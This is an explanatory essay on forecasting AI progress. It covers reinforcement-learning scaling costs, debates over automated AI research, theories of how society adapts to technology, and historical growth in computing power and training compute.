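Reinforcement learning is inefficient because it gives the model little information. A model in pretraining is corrected on every token it predicts, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens before it gets a single score, and a pass or fail carries at most one bit. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that reinforcement learning gives a model 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information to learn from per hour of training than pretraining does.

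Ord thinks companies could ignore this at first because they spent so little on reinforcement learning. In his example, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. But once a company spends equally on the two, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times larger. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached that point in July 2025. xAI trained Grok 4 on 200,000 chips. A further million-fold increase would mean replacing each chip with five data centres of 200,000 chips each, then running them on five years of the world's electricity.

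In November 2025 he therefore expected the cheap gains from reinforcement learning to end after companies used another 10 or 100 times more of it. Longer reasoning would still bring gains, but companies pay for it every time someone uses the model. He also thinks it mostly gives a model more time to solve a problem, rather than making the model more intelligent.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this analysis but disputes how long the costs will last. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens in April 2025 and about 5 million in December, at roughly a third of the cost. The cost of reaching a fixed level of ability seems to fall very roughly 5–10× a year. At that rate, a 1,000-fold increase in the cost of an answer would be reversed in about three to four years. The trend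 may partly reflect small models that do better on tests than in ordinary work, and it doesn't make the newest abilities cheap when they first appear.

Epoch AI also treats the 10,000× figure with caution, because Ord read it from a few points on charts without absolute compute figures. In much smaller experiments, one reinforcement-learning method had more than twice the slope of another. Doubling the slope halves the number of orders of magnitude needed for the same gain, so 10,000× would become 100× and the million in the table would become 1,000. Ord's conclusion about cost depends on OpenAI's early methods being close to the best available, but OpenAI had little reason to optimise them while reinforcement learning was a small part of its training costs.

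Progress since then has been faster than Ord's argument suggests. He wrote that pretraining had stalled, but OpenAI's loss has since fallen much faster than before, and METR found a similar acceleration in the abilities of Anthropic's models. METR concluded that growth in training compute could not explain this acceleration, so Ord may still be right that extra compute improves models only a little. If so, other sources of progress have more than made up for the small gains from compute.

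### Experiments, data and the work of research

The earliest forecasts rely on one of those other sources, AI that speeds up AI research. Ege Erdil, a former Epoch AI researcher who now works at Google DeepMind, doubts that this can go very far without more chips and data. In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025), he argues that research is messy and involves much more than writing code and interpreting results, so automating it should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. Researchers also need compute for experiments, especially to find algorithms that work only at large scale.

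Even researchers who think instantly would have to wait for their experiments to finish, unless they could learn the same thing from fewer of them. A million automated researchers also can't design an experiment around a result they don't have yet. A July 2026 report listed on Epoch AI's *The future of AI* concludes that limits on parallel work could delay runaway progress even after AI has automated research.

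Erdil also expects AI workers to be slower and more expensive than people imagine, because of Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers struggle most with things that evolution made easy for people. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic and 1,000 times faster at translation, but less than ten times faster at tasks like those done by Deep Research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports. He therefore expects AI to overtake human work when the world's AI chips can do more computation than all human brains combined. If computation per dollar keeps rising, $10 trillion a year would, in 20 years, buy about ten times the computation of all human brains.

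A second calculation compares NVIDIA's revenue with the wages paid for work that people could do remotely, which Erdil estimated at about $20 trillion a year worldwide. If the chip company's revenue kept growing exponentially at the same rate, it would reach that figure in seven or eight years, but Erdil expected the growth to slow. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since. In April 2025, his median forecast for the full automation of remote work was about 20 years away, and he gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten.

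In November 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel hosted a debate between Erdil and Kokotajlo. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026) reports that Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. Erdil gave a 10–20% chance that AI would greatly accelerate its own development within three years on a roughly fixed stock of chips. Patel summarises this as a chance of about 20% that such an acceleration produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. In 2025 Erdil had put the chance of a tenfold acceleration in algorithms at about 10% over a decade. The definitions differ, but he seems to have moved somewhat towards his opponents' view.

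Kokotajlo puts the chance before 2029 above 50%. He thinks that once AI has automated AI research, faster progress will quickly remove AI's current weaknesses, such as needing so much data.

Patel used to be more sceptical. Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, could not see why people who expected human-like AI soon were also enthusiastic about training models on tasks with checkable answers. He now expects superintelligence by 2030, partly because AI research has many checkable measures. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, gives the examples of a model's loss on unseen text and how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game.

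Patel also worked with Jerry Han, a Princeton student, to compare public training datasets and network designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. Most of that improvement in data came from better filtering and better methods of generating artificial text. Machine-learning researchers do that work, so AI that automated their jobs could do it too. Tom Davidson likewise argues in Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) that a shortage of data would not stop an intelligence explosion.

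This answers only part of Erdil's objection. Filtering web text doesn't produce a record of how people handle a difficult client or run a factory, and Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. He replies that AI only needs to master AI research first, and that better learning algorithms will then help with everything else. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether AI research is more like mathematics or video editing.

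METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is already about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. This is some evidence for Patel's side, though it is far short of the tenfold acceleration that Erdil doubts. Erdil described his own arguments as "not very strong" and thought that if they were wrong, a software-driven explosion was about as likely as not. In the debate, he and Kokotajlo agreed that even his lower probability is high enough that society needs a plan.

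## Two views of how quickly society adapts

Whether society has time to prepare for very capable AI depends on how quickly laws, firms and working habits can change, which people were arguing about long before modern AI. One view is that technology changes faster than society can adapt. The other is that society sets the pace, because a technology has little effect until people reorganise their work and institutions around it.

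### The view that technology outruns society

The American sociologist William Ogburn introduced the term "cultural lag" in *Social Change with Respect to Culture and Original Nature* (1922). In his theory, inventors mostly combine things that already exist, so every invention gives later inventors more to combine. Doubling the number of elements from ten to twenty, for example, raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190. Inventions therefore tend to accumulate exponentially, as the Society for the History of Technology's *William Fielding Ogburn* explains. They also require adjustments elsewhere, usually in institutions, that people seldom make at once. Ogburn blamed much of this delay, the cultural lag, on habit, tradition and vested interests.

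His main test case was compensation for workplace accidents. Under the older common law, an injured worker had to sue the employer and prove negligence. This worked in a small workshop but not in a factory full of dangerous machinery. Most American states passed compensation laws only after 1910, decades after such factories had become common.

A weakness of the theory, and of its successors, is that calling a law late requires someone to decide what the right adjustment was and when it was due. An employer who opposed compensation laws in 1900 would not have agreed that they were overdue. Critics called the concept subjective, according to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, though many intellectuals kept using it. Osborne, in *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, rejects it altogether, partly because it is so hard to measure and partly because its supporters choose their cases selectively.

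David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, explained why it is so difficult to act sooner. The dilemma he described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) is that a government can easily redirect a new technology but doesn't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, too much depends on the technology for anyone to change it easily. For example, city planners in 1900 could not foresee the effects of mass car ownership, and by 1960, when planners could see them, millions of people lived in suburbs that they could only reach by car. Collingridge recommended favouring choices that are easy to reverse.

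This dilemma, which resembles Bengio and colleagues' "evidence dilemma", would arise even with a technology that never improved after its launch, if people came to rely on it before they understood its effects. Fast growth makes the dilemma worse by shortening the period in which changing course is still easy.

Growth rates became central in later versions. Larry Downes, an American business writer, claimed in *The Laws of Disruption* (2009) that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Legislatures amend one statute at a time and courts decide one case at a time, while the price of computing keeps halving. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gave a fuller account in a 2011 book on what he called the "pacing problem". He argued that many legal frameworks rest on the assumption that a technology will stay much as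 it was when lawmakers wrote the rules, and that legislatures, agencies and courts have themselves become slower. If he is right, the law falls further behind even when technology advances at a steady rate.

In his account of the "exponential gap" (2021), the entrepreneur Azeem Azhar also explains why the technology keeps improving. In an interview for Tech Brew's *Tech is improving at an exponential rate*, he relies on Wright's law, under which the cost of making something falls by a fixed percentage each time producers double the total amount they have made, because they learn by doing. If each doubling cuts the cost by 20%, ten doublings cut it by almost 90%. He thinks regulators learn more slowly because they reason from old precedents, and that corporate lobbying and decades of political hostility to the public sector have weakened them. He expects a lasting gap to concentrate power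 in large companies and lead to political unrest.

Azhar contrasts technology, which advances exponentially, with institutions, which change linearly. In *Exponential change creates a growing gap between the old and new*, Belton (2021) reports as evidence of acceleration that the telephone and the car each took over 50 years to reach 75% of Americans, mobile phones and the internet took 25, and smartphones took under 10. These figures complicate the argument, because they also show households changing their habits faster than they used to. Azhar has better evidence that rules adapt slowly. For example, mortgage lenders charge gig workers more because their procedures assume that borrowers are salaried employees.

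### The speed of control

In *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, approaches the problem through control theory, the study of how to keep a changing system on course. He starts from the point that speed is relative, so nobody would notice if everything accelerated equally. Problems arise when one process accelerates and the process that controls it doesn't.

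Someone steering a boat acts on slightly old information. If the delay is too long, each correction comes after the boat has already begun to turn back, and the boat swings from side to side. Responding faster keeps the course stable. But if the boat becomes quicker to turn and the helmsman reacts no faster, a method of steering that used to work can suddenly fail.

Sandberg applies this to institutions. An empire can hold a distant province only if news of a rebellion reaches the capital, and an army reaches the province, before the rebels have dug in. More generally, an organisation is unlikely to cope with a challenge if

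time to notice + time to understand + time to react > time the challenge takes to develop

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Moscow and Washington, just long enough for the leaders to talk by telephone. It takes about five minutes between Islamabad and Delhi, where leaders need the same kind of deliberation but have almost no time for it.

He calls the difference in speed between computation and its control a "cybernetic gap". An "ethical gap" is the difference between the speed of computation and the speed at which people can decide its purpose. Automation can close some cybernetic gaps. For example, stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading automatically when prices move too far. But a circuit breaker reacts only to the events its designers described in advance, and it may give everyone else false confidence.

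Better computers also can't make every decision faster, because some decisions have to wait for information. In 2013 oil prices jumped after the Israeli military tweeted about a war that had begun 40 years earlier, because traders' algorithms had no time to check what the message meant. Sandberg considers Collingridge's dilemma partly a problem of control because governments likewise can't respond rationally to effects they haven't yet had a chance to observe.

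Sandberg is less fatalistic than most writers in this tradition. An empire can give local governors the power to respond, and a modern state can do something similar with its agencies. Governments can also impose delays on the fast process, as some have proposed for high-frequency trading. Faster computing also strengthens the state, for instance in surveillance, where he thinks oversight of the state has fallen behind.

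### The view that society sets the pace

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the most developed case for the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the world over decades. They divide the path from a research result to a changed society into stages, each with its own limits.

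| Stage | What happens | What slows it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | Researchers develop methods such as large language models | Computing costs, and a tendency to crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn the methods into products | The need to learn from real use, where mistakes are costly |
| Adoption | A person, team or firm decides to use a product | The time people need to learn it and change how they work |
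| Diffusion | Use spreads through the economy | Changes to the structure of firms, social norms and laws |

Forecasts based on compute mostly concern invention. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if invention became arbitrarily fast, because people experience the benefits and most of the risks only once a system is in use.

Safety is the clearest limit on how quickly society adopts AI. In one compilation of about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether someone will reoffend, most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. More complex models are harder to check before use. The health-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool had done well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs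 was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on diagnoses that doctors had already made.

Learning from experience takes longer outside a computer too. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became better than any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and retraining, but the process took over two decades because developers could put only as many cars on the road as was safe. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra says that developers must wait for the data and that people may not want to be test subjects. In offices, much of what employees know isn't written down, so AI systems may have to learn it separately in each organisation.

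People take time to use even a good product well. In September 2025 the two researchers' newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, distinguished deployment, which gives people access to a technology, from diffusion, which depends on how much they use it and for what. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of users tried them on a given day.

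### Electrification as a precedent

The main historical support for this view comes from factories. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David used the history of electric power to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by about 1990. New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but according to History News Network, an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient.

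The reason was the design of the buildings. A steam-powered factory had one huge engine that drove every machine through shafts and belts, so owners stacked the floors around the engine and arranged the machines to suit the shafts instead of the work. Owners who replaced the engine with one large electric motor kept these constraints and gained little. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the machines in the order of production. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the transition to 1880–1930 and finds that the saving in energy mattered less than the extra output from the same labour and capital.

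Electric motors provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half by around 1920. Narayanan and Kapoor put the delay between Edison's first central power station and clear productivity gains at nearly 40 years. Managers had to change how they hired, trained and supervised workers, and they could find the best arrangements only by experiment.

One objection to comparing AI with electrification is that AI needs no new factory, and a developer can give a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that delivering the motors was never the slow part. I think the history of electrification supports them, since owners could buy motors long before they knew how to use them well. David, in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution*, also defends the comparison against sceptics who thought electrification and computerisation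 had little in common.

A more serious difference is that AI may be able to plan a company's reorganisation, write its software and train its staff, whereas an electric motor could not help redesign the factory. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* raises the related possibility that a system trained to a very high level in coding would acquire general skills and then master other fields with little feedback from real use. If so, each round of progress would not have to wait for people to adopt the last one, and the precedent of the electric motor would be much less useful to forecasters.

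### How the normal-technology view has changed

Events since 2025 have not settled whether this view is right. AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies. In a September 2026 post, Narayanan observes that these companies still need engineers, that they release software only moderately faster, and that the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects the same pattern elsewhere, with AI taking over whatever people can specify as a task and people doing the essential but hard-to-define work between those tasks. Lambert (2026), in *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, thinks society resists change more than it did in earlier technological revolutions and that this one could take a century.

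Narayanan (2026) has also stated more clearly what would prove him wrong. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defends the framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He doubts that any single laboratory achievement would put everyone out of work. But he accepts that a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its successors without people, could break human control, and he suggests regulating that loop directly. The AI Futures Project expects such a loop soon, so the two camps now disagree about whether it will happen and whether slow institutions would still matter if it did.

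In the latest restatement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call for more change from institutions than the original essay did. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they say that adapting to advanced AI will require dramatic institutional change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials continue to take years. They ask how regulators could make trials faster without making them less safe, rather than treating the delay as proof that nothing will change quickly.

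Both traditions hold that institutions change slowly, but they disagree about whether a new capability must pass through those institutions before it has large effects. A hospital can't let AI choose treatments until managers, doctors, insurers and regulators have all made changes, so slow institutions delay both the benefits and the mistakes. But a criminal can use AI to break into the hospital's computers without anyone's approval. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in a May 2026 essay that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. They therefore base their case for calm about misuse on better defences, which they admit American governments have been poor at building.

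The claim that society sets the pace is therefore much stronger for jobs and productivity than for cyberattacks. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects, on similar grounds, that gradual effects would not show that AI resembles earlier technologies.

### What "faster than adaptation" could mean

An exponential curve eventually overtakes any straight line if both are measured in the same unit, but training compute and legislation have no common unit. The shape of the curve also depends on the scale. At 5× a year, training compute grows exponentially, but the number of doublings grows linearly, at 2.3 a year. A graph of compute can't show whether each doubling gives lawmakers about the same amount of new work, in which case their workload also grows steadily, or twice as much as the last, in which case they will soon fall behind.

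Cultural lag can persist without getting worse in relative terms. Suppose that laws always suit the technology of three years earlier and that compute grows 5× a year. Today's laws would then suit systems with 1/125 of today's compute. A year later the fraction would still be 1/125, although the difference in FLOP would be five times larger. The ratio gets worse only if the delay lengthens, as Marchant argues, or growth accelerates, as the AI Futures Project expects.

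Time gives the two sides a common unit. Let h be the time from a new capability to its first serious harm, and s the time people need to produce a working safeguard. If they start work only after the harm, they are exposed for the whole of s. If they start as soon as the capability appears, then:

period of exposure = s − h, or zero if h is longer than s

If harm follows after 6 months and a safeguard takes 24, starting immediately still leaves 18 months of exposure. If the safeguard takes only 4 months, starting immediately prevents the harm. Society is too slow in a strict sense when the time a safeguard takes (s) is longer than the time until harm (h), because even perfect alertness would not have been enough. When h is longer and harm still occurs, society has failed to foresee it, which is Collingridge's problem.

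The formula also helps compare policies. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best models are at most a few months ahead of those that anyone can obtain, so restricting access mainly adds a few months to h. They argue that when safeguards take years, governments will gain more by shortening s, for example by helping schools and hospitals secure their computers before an attack.

This measure works best when the dates are clear. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour, and regulators introduced new circuit breakers within weeks. That was far too late to control the crash but soon enough to prepare for another. With slower harms, such as a gradual loss of entry-level jobs, people will disagree about when the harm began and which policy counts as a safeguard, so Osborne's objection applies again. Harms that someone prevented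 have no date, so a list of past cases will omit them and make society look slower than it is. The length of s also hardly matters if the first harm is irreversible.

Another possible measure is the share of AI's capability that people use, which one could estimate by comparing the fraction of working hours that AI could handle with the fraction it does handle. Surveys that count users are a poor substitute, because 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024 but it assisted with only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. The following figures are invented.

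| | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working hours AI could handle | 10% | 40% |
| Working hours it does handle | 2% | 12% |
| Share of capability in use | 20% | 30% |
| Unused capability | 8 points | 28 points |

Society appears to be catching up because use has grown faster than capability in relative terms, but it also appears to be falling behind because the amount of unused capability has more than tripled. Both descriptions are correct, and a writer can support either view by choosing one row.

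The top row is also hard to measure. Nobody in 1890 could have said how much work electric motors could do, because that depended on factories nobody had designed yet. Tests of AI models don't provide the figure either, since evaluating a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful, as Narayanan notes in slides titled *AI as Normal Technology*. He and Kapoor would rather build the product and test it with professionals in realistic conditions. Such a trial can show whether one product helps with one kind of work, but not what share of all working hours AI could handle.

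The two camps would also interpret a low share differently. Azhar sees unused capability as a sign of institutions under strain, while Narayanan and Kapoor think it gives people time to decide how to use the technology. A high share isn't necessarily reassuring, because a company can hand most of its work to AI before anyone has settled who is liable for the AI's mistakes. Share in use measures how far people have taken up a capability, while h and s measure whether they have protected themselves from it. A country could do well on share in use and badly on h and s, or the reverse.

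## How fast computing power has grown

Anyone who claims that AI is outpacing society needs a reliable measure of how fast the technology is changing. Computing power has the longest record of any part of AI, but that record combines several series that measure different things. The oldest cover the number of parts on a chip and the cost of a calculation, while the newest estimate how much computation developers use to train a single model.

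### Components on a chip

The best-known series began with Gordon Moore, then head of research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) worked out how many components a chip should have to minimize the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging, but it also makes a defect that ruins the chip more likely. Suppose every chip costs $10 to make. If 80% of chips with 50 components work, each working component costs 25 cents. If only 30% of chips with 100 components work, each working component costs 33 cents, so the smaller chip is the better choice.

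In 1965, chips with about 50 components had the lowest cost per component, and that number was doubling every year. Moore expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he based this projection on only five data points, from 1959 to 1964. The first is a single transistor in 1959, and doubling every year from there gives 65,536 components by 1975.

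In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, forecast that growth would slow to a doubling every two years from about 1980. Engineers had gained a lot by packing components more tightly, and he thought they had little unused space left. At the slower rate, the number of components on a chip grows 32-fold in a decade, compared with 1,024-fold when it doubles every year. The 18-month doubling that people often quote comes from another Intel executive, David House, who was talking about chip performance.

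Moore's law describes how many components manufacturers can cheaply put on a chip. It doesn't directly measure the chip's speed or how much computation a dollar buys.

### The cost and energy of a computation

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus compared clerks working by hand, mechanical calculators and electronic computers by how fast they could do standard calculations and what the work cost. He found that computing had improved since manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion (41 to 46 doublings), depending on the standard he used.

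Progress in computing power was modest until about the Second World War and much faster afterwards. Rapid growth therefore began with relays and vacuum tubes, before integrated circuits existed. Engineers have replaced the underlying technology several times without ending the trend, which is good evidence that growth will outlast today's chips. But the break in the 1940s shows that the growth rate can change abruptly.

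Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, combined Nordhaus's performance data with measurements of computers' power use. In *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (2011), Koomey, Berard and colleagues found that computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009. At that rate, efficiency improves about 80-fold in a decade. Koomey later found that the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.7 years after 2000, which gives a 13-fold improvement per decade.

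### The end of Dennard scaling

The slowdown in efficiency has a physical cause. For decades, smaller transistors were also faster and used less power. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, explained why in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974). The power a transistor uses as it switches is roughly:

power = capacitance × voltage² × switching frequency

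Capacitance is the amount of charge a transistor must move for each volt. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, capacitance falls by the same factor and the transistor can switch 1.4 times as often. If they also reduce the voltage by a factor of 1.4, the square of the voltage halves, and so does the transistor's power use. The transistor also takes up half the area, so the chip produces no more heat per square millimetre than before.

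| Effect of shrinking each dimension by 1.4 | Voltage also falls by 1.4 | Voltage stays the same |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transistors per unit of area | 2× | 2× |
| Switching frequency | 1.4× | 1.4× |
| Power per transistor | 0.5× | 1× |
| Heat per unit of area | 1× | 2× |

While voltage kept falling, each generation of chips could do about 2.8 times as much computation in the same area for the same power. This pattern, called Dennard scaling, ended around 2005 because engineers could not keep lowering the voltage. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and lowering the voltage at which it switches on by a tenth of a volt increases that leakage roughly tenfold. Once the voltage stopped falling, smaller and faster transistors would have doubled the heat per unit of area with each generation. Processors for personal computers had reached almost 4 billion cycles a second by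 2005, and their top speed has less than doubled since.

Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, so they used the extra ones to build several processors side by side. This helps only when a program can divide its work into parts that run at the same time. Neural networks suit this design unusually well because most of their computation is multiplying large matrices, which involves millions of small multiplications that don't depend on each other. Graphics chips already had hundreds of simple processors for drawing images, and AlexNet was trained on two of these chips in less than a week.

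Chip designers then specialised further. NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, has circuits that only multiply small matrices. They use 16-bit numbers, which are less precise than the usual 32-bit ones but need much smaller circuits. These matrix circuits let the chip do 125 trillion operations a second, about eight times its speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic.

Because of these changes, computation kept getting cheaper after Dennard scaling ended. Epoch AI compares two NVIDIA chips, the P100 from 2016 and the recent GB300. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation but has roughly 200 times the performance, so performance per dollar grew about 37-fold, or about 1.5× a year over nine years.

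### OpenAI's estimate and later data

None of these series measures how much computation developers use to train AI models. OpenAI published the first influential estimate in *AI and Compute* (Amodei and Hernandez, 2018). It found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012, a figure Hernandez and Brown later used. This compute had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown about 11.5× a year. Moore's two-year doubling would have given about a sixfold increase over the same period.

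Later models used far less computing power than that trend implied. If growth had continued at the same rate after AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system at the end of OpenAI's series, the largest training run would have reached about 8 × 10^28 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly 4,000 times less.

AlphaGo Zero was a poor end point for measuring growth in compute. Epoch AI points out that it and a sister system, AlphaGo Master, used most of their compute to simulate games to learn from. Epoch AI's current list gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 1/200 of what OpenAI's figures imply, probably because the new estimate leaves out most of those games. Using the new estimate, compute grew only about 4.2× a year between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero.

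Still, the rapid growth that OpenAI measured did happen. Google's translation system GNMT, from September 2016, used about 14,000 times as much compute as AlexNet had four years earlier, which is growth of 11× a year. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that early experiments used much less hardware than was available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters, at around 10^22 FLOP. If so, OpenAI measured a period of catching up and extrapolated it as a lasting trend.

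Epoch AI's larger dataset shows slower growth. The training compute of notable models grew 4.1× a year from 2010 to May 2024, with a 90% interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Among frontier models, those in the top ten by training compute at their release, growth slowed to about 4.2× a year after 2018. Including the two AlphaGo systems lowers the estimate to 3.3× because they raise the starting point.

The computing power used to train language models as a group grew much faster, at 9.5× a year from mid-2017, because these models started small and caught up with the rest of the field. The ten largest had caught up by about mid-2020, and their training compute has grown around 5× a year since. Forecasters most often quote this 5× rate, for which Epoch AI now gives a 90% interval of 4× to 6×.

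Epoch AI also checked whether these rates could have been used to predict GPT-4's training compute from that of GPT-3, which used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020. Growth of 4× a year gives 1 × 10^25 FLOP by March 2023, and 5× gives 3 × 10^25. The estimate for GPT-4 lies between them. The trend is harder to measure over short periods. Between February 2022 and May 2024, the best estimate of growth for notable models was 4.4× a year, but the 90% interval ran from 1.5× to 11.8×. Two years of data may therefore be too little to reveal a serious slowdown.

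### Estimating the compute of undisclosed models

Many developers no longer publish how much compute they use, so outsiders must estimate it. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes three methods. The most reliable is to count operations from the size of the model and its training data, using the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

When a developer reveals its hardware instead, Epoch AI works from the number and speed of the chips and the length of the run. OpenAI, for example, reported that it trained its image model ImageGPT for about 2,500 V100-days. A day has 86,400 seconds, and Epoch AI assumes that the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed:

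2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

When a developer doesn't reveal enough to calculate a model's training compute, Epoch AI estimates it by comparing the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. Epoch AI warns researchers to exclude these estimates when studying how compute affects ability, because the reasoning would be circular.

Estimates of training compute can be far from the true figure. Epoch AI labels an estimate "Confident" if it is 90% sure that the figure is within a factor of 3 of the truth, "Likely" if within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" if within a factor of about 31. The GPT-4 estimate is speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the model's hardware and training time. Its range runs from about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly what DeepMind used for Gopher in 2021, to 6.5 × 10^26, more than the estimate for Grok 4 in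 2025. At 5× growth a year, an error of 31× equals a little over two years of growth.

The growth rate is more reliable than the estimates of individual models' compute. Suppose compute grows 5× a year and we compare two models released five years apart. If the estimate for the later model is ten times too high, the growth rate appears to be 7.9× a year; if it is ten times too low, the rate appears to be 3.2×. With hundreds of models, random errors like these mostly cancel out. Errors in the same direction don't, so if secretive companies have recently used much more compute than outsiders assume, the measured growth rate is too low.

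Secrecy makes the latest part of the trend the least certain. The largest training run in Epoch AI's list is Grok 4's, from July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the trend held, the largest run of November 2026 would be more than eight times as big, at around 4 × 10^27 FLOP.

### Current growth rates

Epoch AI gave these figures in November 2026. The doubling times follow from the growth rates.

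| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute of frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | Since 2020 |
| Cost of training | 3.5× | 6.6 months | No start date given |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | Since 2024 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 21 months | Since 2023 |

Epoch AI calculates performance per dollar by adding up the computing power of the AI chips that companies bought in each quarter and dividing by what they paid. Its data cover 24 kinds of chip over 12 quarters, and the fitted trend is 1.49× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. The 1.49× figure is therefore an average over little more than one change of chip generation, which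 is a weak basis for a long extrapolation.

Prices also include profit. Epoch AI counts NVIDIA's chips at the price customers pay, but it counts Google's at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. Partly for this reason, Google's TPU v6e has about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of NVIDIA's GB300. If companies bought fewer NVIDIA chips and made more of their own, measured performance per dollar would rise even if chip technology did not improve.

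The cost of training needs a definition too, because a company keeps its chips after a run ends. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts the value the chips lose during a run, rather than their full purchase price. It assumes that price-performance improves by a factor of 1.38 (0.14 orders of magnitude) a year, so a chip loses value at a rate of about 32% a year. If a chip is worth $30,000 when a three-month run starts, the run's share is $30,000 × 0.25 × 0.32, or $2,400. Servers, networking and energy add to this. GPT-4 cost $40 million to train by this method, although the hardware cost about $800 million to buy.

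These costs cover only the final run and exclude staff. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model, including experiments and failed attempts, takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as the final run.

The chip sales figure is the broadest because it covers chips for every purpose, not just the largest training runs. Sales grew about 6× in 2023, in the rush that followed ChatGPT, then slowed to 2.5× a year. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before NVIDIA's next generation of chips. If training compute keeps growing 5× a year while the supply of new chips grows 2.5×, the largest runs must keep getting longer or use a growing share of the world's chips, and neither can continue indefinitely.

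### How much of the growth comes from spending

Training compute equals the money spent multiplied by the FLOP each dollar buys, so its growth rate is the product of theirs:

3.5 × 1.49 = 5.2

This is close to the measured 5×. Because the factors multiply, their logarithms show how much each contributes:

spending's share = ln 3.5 / (ln 3.5 + ln 1.49) = 1.25 / 1.65 = 76%

About three-quarters of the growth therefore comes from spending more, and one-quarter from chips that do more per dollar. The two rates may cover different periods, so part of the close match could be luck. Epoch AI's compute and cost estimates for individual models provide a rough check.

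| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Cost | FLOP per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 | $2 million | 1.6 × 10^17 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | $40 million | 5.3 × 10^17 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | $500 million | 1.0 × 10^18 |

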